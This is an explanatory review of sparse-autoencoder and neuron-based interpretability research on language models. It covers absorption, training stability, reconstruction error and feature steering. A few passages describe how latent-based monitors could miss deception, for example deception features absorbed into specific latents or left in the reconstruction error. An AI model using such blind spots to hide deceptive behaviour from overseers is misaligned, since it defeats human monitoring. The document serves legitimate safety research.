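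Chanin and colleagues studied absorption using first letters, because the correct answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word for the model to complete. For each letter, they trained a probe on the activations at the word, then looked for the latent that best matched it. None of the dictionaries identified first letters as well as the probes.

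In one dictionary with 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the probe detects the S there and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 is active on "short" and its variants.

Latent 1085 supplies the missing S direction. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but on "short" it is about five times as strong as the main latent usually is. It therefore adds about as much of the S direction as the main latent usually does. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the model's score for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent did. After the researchers removed the S direction from latent 1085, ablating it had little effect.

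The loss explains why this happens. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length one. The activation is s for a typical S word and s + w for "short". Consider two latents:

- the general latent has encoder row s − δw and decoder column s
- the specific latent has encoder row w and decoder column w + δs

Here δ is the amount of absorption, from 0 to 1. On "short", the general latent's value is 1 − δ and the specific latent's value is 1, so the reconstruction is

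(1 − δ)s + (w + δs) = s + w.

This is perfect for every δ, and so is the reconstruction of other S words. Only the penalty changes:

| δ | General latent on "short" | Specific latent on "short" | Values weighted by column length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |

Training therefore favours full absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a slightly simpler penalty. They also trained small SAEs on four known features. The SAEs recovered all four perfectly when the features occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. When that feature occurred with the other 95% of the time instead of always, the general latent stayed active at about two-thirds of its usual strength.

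"A is for Absorption" reports absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on cases that a more specific latent covers, in every language-model dictionary it tested, including hundreds of published ones. Absorption was worse in larger and sparser dictionaries. The paper's measure probably underestimates it, since it counts only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. The tests cover only spelling in small models, but the same argument applies to any general feature with common special cases, including deception. If a separate latent covers fake receipts, the deception latent may be inactive on them, and switching off the deception latent may not stop the model from writing them. Researchers can find the cases a first-letter latent misses by checking it against a list of words, but they have no complete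 list of deceptions to check a deception latent against.

Dorrell's more general result is that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another one is. For example, a "labrador" latent can't coexist with a "dog" latent that is active on all dogs, however the model represents dogs and labradors. Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary and found no pair that broke this rule on the kind of text used for training, though some pairs broke it on French Wikipedia and computer code. The absence of nested latents is therefore not evidence that the model lacks nested features.

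### Are there smallest parts?

Dictionaries of different sizes might all be built from one set of basic parts, even if they divide concepts differently. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. They tested whether dictionaries for GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B are complete and whether their features can be divided.

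One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to add latents to it from a larger one. Adding a latent from a GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents to one with 768 lowered the reconstruction error if the small dictionary lacked that information. It raised the error if the small dictionary already had the information, because the reconstruction then included it twice. The 657 latents without a close match in the small dictionary mostly lowered the error, which shows that the small dictionary was incomplete.

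Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their latents may be combinations of simpler features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square with "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no new information.

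Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder columns of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had to rebuild each column from about four of 2,304 new directions. The column for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The new directions closely resembled the latents of an ordinary small dictionary.

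An SAE will divide any collection of vectors into parts, so this result doesn't show that GPT-2 itself represents Einstein as a combination. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the columns, and the remaining 45% could include something specific to Einstein. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a latent in a large dictionary is a basic unit.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the best reply. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a long fixed list, and that these features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. It proves that any shorter list that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least 2K features at once. The paper's example is a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word when both are present, but describing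 a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

They also prove that, with the right sparsity, a dictionary too small to hold the whole list will approximately recover the most common features. Larger dictionaries should then keep these and add rarer ones. A general latent that disappears through splitting should eventually return as dictionaries grow.

Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in dictionaries with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger dictionary. For word prefixes, places and species, the dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents best recovered both general and specific features. Some general features became harder to find as the dictionary grew and then easier again.

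This is strong evidence that splitting is only part of what happens, but it may not apply to a GPT's activations at individual tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity kept falling as dictionaries grew to a million latents. The theory also applies to dictionaries with fewer latents than the model has features, whereas Dorrell's result of endless splitting assumes practically unlimited latents. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so it is hard to say which result better describes a given dictionary.

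### Same activations, different latents

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed.

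The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair latents between dictionaries in the way that maximized their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner whether they matched by encoder or by decoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% for dictionaries with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each still had no match in any of the others.

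Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 on detection, although its alignment with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Each run therefore misses some interpretable patterns that another run finds.

How much SAEs disagree depends on their design and training. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding latents reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents in common. Agreement can be misleadingly high if all the SAEs start from the same weights. Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had done this for every SAE in Gemma Scope. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of another design, the archetypal SAE, to shared starting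 weights.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are less pessimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and, comparing only the decoder columns, estimated that latents reappear about 75% of the time on average. Most latents belonged either to a larger group that reappeared in nearly every run or to a smaller group that reappeared in almost none.

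Removing the stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more of the unstable latents because those are active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones.

Together, the unstable latents also covered much the same region of activation space in every run. The runs therefore seem to capture the same information but divide it along different directions. This could happen with curved features or with flat regions that have no natural axes. The division still matters to a developer who edits one latent at a time. A latent with a small average effect may also matter for safety, since a dangerous behaviour may be rare.

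### Making the answer unique

Statisticians call a method *identifiable* if enough data leads it to a single answer. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies this standard to SAEs. With unlimited data, two training runs should give nearly the same directions and nearly the same latent values for every activation, apart from differences in order or sign. Passing this test wouldn't prove that the latents are the model's own, because two runs can produce the same wrong answer. But if two runs produce different answers, they can't both have found the only correct set of latents.

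Two SAEs with identical dictionaries could still assign different latent values to the same activation. With the three directions at 120 degrees, for example, 2d₁ and 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ describe the same activation. Nelson and colleagues prove that a similar ambiguity can occur in sparse dictionaries.

They show that the answer becomes nearly unique under four conditions. The reconstruction must be accurate, the training data must cover the activations densely, the features must occur in varied combinations, and directions that are active together must be close to right angles. The last condition is a form of the *restricted isometry property*:

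(1 − ε)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖z‖²,

where z is the list of latent values, D is the dictionary and ε is small. It means that the reconstruction Dz has nearly the same length as the list of values, so different lists can't produce the same reconstruction. Checking every possible combination of latents would take far too long, so Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data.

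Other theories derive a unique solution from different assumptions. Peng and colleagues assume that features are sparse and occur in varied combinations. Cui and colleagues require extreme sparsity, which also makes the solution unique. They suggest giving less weight to errors in the most polysemantic dimensions when features overlap.

Nelson and colleagues built their conditions into a new SAE. It allows negative latent values, penalizes overlap between directions that are active together, and refines the latent values over five steps instead of one. They measured how far two runs agree on which latents are active, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical):

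| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| All three changes | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The full version almost solved the problem on artificial activations made from 4,096 random directions. On Pythia, it had the lowest reconstruction error but was slightly less stable than a standard SAE. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower stability to the difficulty of training it. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations are not sums of a few separate directions, in which case better training alone would not produce a unique answer. The theory gives conditions that would make dictionaries reproducible, but it does not yet establish whether real language models meet them.

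### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

If an SAE reveals what a model has learned, it should find much less in a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its untrained starting version and with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of a similar size. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, so even a repeated word had a different vector each time.

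They trained SAEs on all of these, had a language model describe 100 latents from each, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The trained and random versions were often similar on the usual reconstruction measures too.

Even a random network gives the same token a consistent starting vector, and each word occurs rarely in text. An SAE can therefore find a latent for a single word, and a language model can describe that latent accurately. The latents of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract features.

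The experiment shows that a high average interpretability score is not evidence that a dictionary has found anything the model learned, though the latents of trained models may still be meaningful. Scores did differ between trained and randomized versions of the smallest models, as they had in the one-layer model whose weights Bricken and colleagues shuffled. More importantly, turning up the Arabic latent provided a kind of evidence that a fuzzing score can't. Any claim based on description scores alone should include a comparison with a random network.

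### What the latents leave out

The latents describe only part of an activation. Even the large dictionary for GPT-4 left out enough to noticeably harm the model's predictions. Some of what it left out has structure, so it could matter more for safety than random noise would.

Leask and colleagues use the phrase "make sure" to show that a dictionary's error is larger where it lacks a feature. Their GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase, and the one with 768 latents does not. The smaller dictionary's average error was 2.70 where the "make sure" latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active. The larger dictionary's error rose by only half as much. The same pattern held on average across all 657 latents that the smaller dictionary lacked.

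Dorrell derives which features an optimal dictionary can leave in the error. A feature can stay there if its strength varies widely while each latent is inactive, so a feature that is largely independent of the latents can remain undetected. A feature that occurs only with an existing latent gets mixed into that latent instead. Adding latents doesn't always help, because with an L1 penalty a new latent is worthwhile only if it removes more than a certain amount of error, and a weak feature may account for less than that.

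The remainder can also grow when a dictionary is used on text unlike its training data. When Dorrell ran dictionaries trained on web pages over code, they left out structure related to spaces and indentation. A developer who trains a dictionary on ordinary web text and uses it to monitor an AI agent writing software could have the same problem. Dorrell's conditions can be used to check for it with little effort.

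Neither study looked for dangerous features in the error, so we don't know whether it contains any. If it does, a monitor that reads only the latents will miss them. Editing won't remove them either, because researchers often add the error back after changing a latent, as Chanin and colleagues did, to avoid disturbing the rest of the model. If the error contained a feature for deceiving the user, that feature would then pass to the next layer unchanged. Leaving the error out would remove the feature, but also everything else the dictionary had failed to rebuild.

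## Could researchers use the model's own neurons instead?

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by studying the model's own neurons. Neurons don't depend on the random starting weights of a second network, and using them adds no reconstruction error. Most researchers moved away from them around 2023 because few neurons seemed to make sense. In 2026 several teams argued that this was largely a mistake.

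### The case against neurons

In the blind comparison by Bricken and colleagues, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project at OpenAI had a language model describe neurons and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, cites both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) but now thinks that most neurons are understandable.

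Templeton and colleagues checked whether the latents in Claude 3 Sonnet duplicated neurons by comparing each latent in a random sample with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so it could account for at most 9% of the variation in the latent. A dictionary therefore finds something other than single neurons. The neurons may still be meaningful, because a latent could combine several neurons that each make sense.

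Neurons in Llama and Qwen models also differ from those in the one-layer model, which used ReLU. Each neuron takes two dot products with the stream, passes one of them (the gate) through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiplies the result by the other. If the gate is 3 and the other dot product is −2, the output is about 2.86 × −2 = −5.7, so the neuron subtracts its vector from the stream instead of adding it. A neuron may therefore have one meaning when its output is positive and another when it is negative. Cammarata counts these two *poles* separately, so a neuron with two unrelated poles can still count as two clean units.

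### Circuits made of neurons

Some of the evidence against neurons came from studies of *circuits*, the small parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour. These studies compared latents with the numbers in an MLP layer's output, where the matrix W₂ has already mixed the neurons together, so they didn't test individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the neurons before this mixing.

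They tested Llama 3.1 8B on matching verbs to subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the preference, kept the top contributors and set all the others to their average values. They measured a circuit's *faithfulness* as

(P_circuit − P_none) / (P_model − P_none),

where P is the strength of the preference and P_none is its strength when every neuron is at its average. A score of 1 means that the chosen neurons are enough. They also set only the chosen neurons to their averages, to check that the preference then disappears.

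Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. A better attribution method, RelP, eliminated this difference. It holds some quantities, such as the attention fractions, fixed at their values for the current input, which makes the calculation linear. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests.

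Arora and colleagues also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high attribution and picked 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing one neuron in the "say a capital" group could usually switch the top answer from the capital to the state. These results resemble the steps Templeton and colleagues found with latents for the question about Kobe Bryant.

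This is strong evidence that neurons can replace latents for tracing simple behaviours, but the circuits still aren't easy to read. The researchers hand-picked fewer than a tenth of the 257 neurons, and the group for "state" didn't change the top answer. On the verb task, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

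### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Researchers do not yet understand the other 2–4%.

The remaining mixtures come from what Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" later also detected "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might conclude that the neuron detected unrelated things.

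Cammarata also argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, including some in *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote. In one image-model circuit from that paper, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Re-examination showed that no later neuron used that combination. The last layer of the same model, InceptionV1, had almost no interpretable neurons. After changes to the architecture, but not to the model's size or training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

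Cammarata trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but their neurons didn't combine unrelated things. Based on the toy models of superposition, we would expect smaller models to combine unrelated things more often. Cammarata's result is therefore good evidence against superposition in the neurons of one image model. The case for language models depends more on the audits and on how the auditors define a job.

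*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model. Each MLP layer in this model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron outputs in the chosen experts to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

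Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's activations by which earlier parts of the model caused them and which later parts used them. Most neurons had only one group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it. Using only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A description can pass this test by getting the general topic right, because random text is rarely about that topic. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict the neuron's output token by token where the neuron was strongly active. Replacing the real output with these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off. This test gives better evidence than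 a description score alone because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the model uses.

### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the residual stream. They describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" in response to two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by the texts that activate it, but its output has one meaning. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had already described every neuron in this model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, but their description of this one doesn't mention John.

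Shone and Dunlap use a tool called the J-lens to interpret a neuron's output vector w. Elie explains in *J-space, open models* that the tool measures how a small change to the stream at one layer affects the last layer, then averages these measurements over many prompts to get a matrix J. Multiplying w by J, then multiplying the result by the model's token vectors, shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely.

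Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

A neuron with a clean output can still be risky to edit. Switching off the John neuron to disrupt answers about password cracking could also affect answers about the Gospels. A developer needs to know every context in which the model uses a neuron, and the 1% figure doesn't measure that.

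### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their descriptions and their J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

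A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so a developer can also use that vector for steering. These vectors changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons may therefore give much the same steering results without a dictionary or labelled data. For detection, a developer who already has good labels should probably train a classifier.

The *Neuron Persona Library* tested the vector of each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons by pushing the neuron up and then down and asking the model, "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus. But the pushes were large. Each started at 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream and was reduced only if the reply was incoherent. The experiment also used only one prompt, and Claude Haiku 5.5 assigned the labels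 without any human check. It shows that the vectors can have striking effects, but not what the neurons do in ordinary use.

### How clean is clean?

The 90% estimate depends on which activations count. One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some people would count these as one job and others as several. Cammarata says the threshold for weak activations makes a big difference, and warns against relying too heavily on a single score.

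Sparsity also looks different at other scales. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. In each of the four families of ordinary (non-MoE) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
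|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. The 286,000 neurons in the largest model come to about 4,600 per layer, whereas Sonnet's dictionaries used fewer than 300 latents per token at one layer. The comparison is rough because the two methods allow different amounts of error, but it suggests that a full description of what a model computes for a token would need many more neurons than latents. This is compatible with the 200-neuron circuits, because choosing between "does" and "do" is only a small part of that computation.

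inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues had left one part of the model untouched, an expert that runs on every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the figure down to 12%. The MoE design may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other MoE models, the experts' neurons owed much of their apparent selectivity to the router, which had already sorted the tokens. Nobody has shown that this happens in the model Tigges and colleagues used.

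Weak activations could still carry something important, despite the small rise in loss. If a model spread a rare feature over thousands of neurons, each might be only weakly active, and removing all the weak activations would delete the feature. The average loss on ordinary text would barely change, just as when a dictionary lacks a rare feature.

The choice of text matters for the descriptions too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the Goodfire results hold for jailbreaks, system prompts, gibberish, tokens that trigger strange behaviour, and patterns a model must learn from the prompt. Safety researchers especially care about these cases because they want to predict dangerous behaviour before it occurs. A good description of how a neuron responds to web text might fail on the inputs an attacker would choose.

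### Where there are no neurons

Even if each neuron responded to only one concept, that wouldn't make the residual stream readable. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, and each adds a vector to a stream with only 12,288 dimensions, so at most 12,288 of these vectors can all be at right angles to one another. Attention layers also add vectors to the stream, and the stream's own axes are arbitrary.

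Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs the compression more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, both sides are partly correct, since researchers could study an MLP layer through its neurons but would still need a dictionary or a probe for information that has accumulated in the stream.

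Some researchers at Anthropic still regard neurons as polysemantic. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe each neuron as contributing to several features in ways that depend on context, and dictionary learning as one remedy. They also point out that, whatever units researchers choose, the weights can appear to connect unrelated units because the residual stream is crowded. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many apparent connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. Clean neurons would probably have misleading connections too, so researchers would have to run the model to find out which connections matter.

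The most direct human comparison favours dictionaries. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) ran three experiments with 481 people in total. Participants had to recognize what the images that most activated a unit had in common, then apply that pattern to new images. They did so more reliably for dictionary units than for neurons, especially in deeper layers. But the experiments used two older image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, so they are weak evidence about a recent GPT. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with latents in a language model and found them about equally sparse, but they measured effects on grammar and did not test how well people understood each unit.

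### What it would save

If the challengers are right that researchers can use neurons instead, finding features would take much less computation. Running Llama 3.1 405B on 10 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²¹ operations and yields the activations of every neuron in every layer. That is roughly a ninth of the illustrative estimate for training one dictionary at one layer of GPT-4. The GPT-4 estimate also leaves out the computation needed to run the model and collect its activations. At Paulo and colleagues' estimated price for describing latents, describing all of GPT-3's neurons would cost about $940, or twice that for both poles. Descriptions from agents that run experiments would presumably cost more.

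Using neurons saves more compute when a concept is rare. A concept that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as much text to observe with either neurons or latents. A dictionary also needs about ten times as many latents, so its training compute can rise 100-fold, while the compute for recording neurons rises only tenfold. Researchers can also compare a model with its fine-tuned version neuron by neuron, without adapting a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap used this comparison to help find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had introduced.

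A model with a few million neurons can't have a separate neuron for each of a billion rare concepts, so it must represent most of them with combinations of neurons. Researchers then have to find the right combination for each concept, and a developer who wants to remove one fact may have to change many neurons that the model also uses for other facts.

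## How is a feature edited, and how precise is the edit?

A developer edits a feature by changing the activations at one layer while the model runs. A latent gives the direction of the change, and the developer chooses its size. The later layers then process the changed activations as usual.

### One edit, step by step

With an SAE, editing latent i takes five steps at each token:

1. Run the model up to the layer that the SAE describes, which gives the activation x.
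2. Encode x into latent values, one of which is fᵢ.
3. Replace fᵢ with a chosen value c and leave the other latents as they are.
4. Decode the new list of values and add back the reconstruction error, x − x̂.
5. Continue the run from the result.

Most of this cancels out. The new value changes the decoder's output by (c − fᵢ)dᵢ, and adding the error back restores everything the SAE failed to rebuild:

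x_new = x̂ + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ + (x − x̂) = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ.

The edit therefore uses only the latent's value and direction from the dictionary. This is how Templeton and colleagues could steer Claude 3 Sonnet even though their dictionaries were incomplete. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) leaves out the error, so later layers receive only the reconstruction, and the model's predictions change somewhat even when c equals fᵢ.

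Setting c to zero is ablation, which changes nothing at tokens where the latent is inactive. Clamping sets the latent to the same c at every token, whatever its value was before. The developer can even choose a negative c, which the encoder would never produce, to push the activation the opposite way. Another option is to ignore the latent's value and add the same vector everywhere. Suppose a latent has the values 0, 3 and 8 on three tokens:

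| Edit | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clamping to 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Adding 5dᵢ | 5 | 8 | 13 |

Clamping to 5 strengthens the feature on the first two tokens but weakens it on the third. To avoid such reversals, Duan added a fixed vector instead in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026). Adding a vector also requires no encoder, so the vector can come from a neuron or labelled examples.

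All of these edits are temporary. To make a lasting change, developers usually *fine-tune* the model, training its weights further on examples of the behaviour they want. *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Neither method requires a dictionary, but without one the developer doesn't find out which features have changed. Lasting edits can have side effects too. Duan notes that editing weights directly can alter knowledge that nobody meant to change.

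### When the latent misreads

An edit can only be as accurate as the latent's value. In the example of three directions at 120 degrees, the activation 2d₁ + d₂ is (1.5, 0.866), and latent 1 reads 1.5 instead of 2. Ablating it gives

(1.5, 0.866) − 1.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 0.866).

Removing the whole feature would have left d₂, which is (−0.5, 0.866). The edited activation is 0.5d₁ + d₂, so a quarter of the feature remains. If the developer encodes the result to check it, latent 1 is exactly zero, and the edit appears to have worked. Clamping has the same problem. Setting latent 1 to 4 adds 2.5d₁, which brings the feature's true strength to 4.5.

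A wrong direction causes a different error. If a dictionary has merged "punctuation" and "comma" into one latent, ablating that latent removes both.

To measure such errors in a real model, researchers need to know what a perfect edit would do. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used a task where this is known. GPT-2 Small must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is Mary. The relevant facts are the two names and their order. The researchers used labelled sentences to compute a direction for each possible value of these facts, then compared edits using those directions with edits using SAE latents. They judged both by how closely they matched the effect of swapping in the whole activation from a sentence that differed only in the fact being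 changed.

The test was generous to the SAEs because, for each sentence, an algorithm picked which latents to remove and which to add, regardless of what the latents meant. The SAEs still controlled the model less well than the labelled directions did. SAEs trained only on sentences of this kind needed fewer changes than SAEs trained on general web text.

Makelov and colleagues identified two problems that make edits less precise. When two relevant concepts differed even slightly in strength, an SAE tended to learn only the stronger one. SAEs tended to split a property with two possible values into many latents with no clear meaning. Both also appeared in small artificial examples, so they are probably not specific to this task.

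### A bridge and a misspelled variable

The best-known feature edit is much less subtle. Templeton and colleagues clamped Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times the highest value it had reached on the SAE's training text, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with this kind of edit, for 24 hours.

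Their experiments with a latent for errors in code are more informative, because a program has a correct output. The latent was active on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It was also active on other errors, such as dividing by zero. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum, Sonnet made up an error message for a correct program that added two numbers. When they clamped it to minus five times the maximum, Sonnet was given a program containing the typo and predicted the output the program would have had without the typo. With a slightly longer prompt, Sonnet rewrote the program with the typo corrected, although this depended on the prompt's exact details.

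Another latent was active on functions that add numbers. When this latent was set to five times its maximum activation, Sonnet gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2, and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

The researchers had interpreted these latents from the texts that activate them, and the edits had effects that matched those interpretations on texts where the latents are normally inactive. This is good evidence that the model uses the directions in roughly the way their names suggest. But Templeton and colleagues usually had to set a latent to a value outside the range seen in ordinary text, perhaps because a concept normally activates several related latents together and they were changing only one. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the latent's maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model wrote nonsense, such as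 the same token over and over.

Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with a simpler kind of steering vector, made by averaging the activations on examples with a concept and subtracting the average on examples without it. They took seven cases in which a latent had worked and built a vector for each from a handful of examples. The vectors worked about as well in two cases and failed in the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors. This comparison favours latents, because it includes only cases where latents had succeeded and the vectors were built from very few examples. The researchers expected that vectors made from more examples might do as well or better.

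### What else changes

The demonstrations on Sonnet show that edits can have striking effects, but a developer also needs to know what else they change. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured this for 29 latents related to social bias and politics by giving Sonnet multiple-choice tests of knowledge and bias at edit strengths from −20 to 20.

Strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy in the knowledge tests for any of the 29 latents. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range, and at the extremes the model could become unusable. The rest of the study used only strengths within that range.

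Some edits had the effect that the latent's label suggests. Turning up a latent for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. Turning up a latent labelled "gender bias awareness", which activates on discussions of gender bias, raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A developer might expect a latent with that label to lower the gender bias score. But the label describes the topic of the texts that activate the latent, and doesn't indicate whether turning it up will make the model more or less biased.

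The most promising latent was one for presenting multiple perspectives. At a strength of 5, it reduced the overall bias score by about 3%, with reductions of 17% for age and 7% for disability, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. A latent for political neutrality was less reliable. It moved the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to a neutral 50%, but increased anti-immigration answers by 24%.

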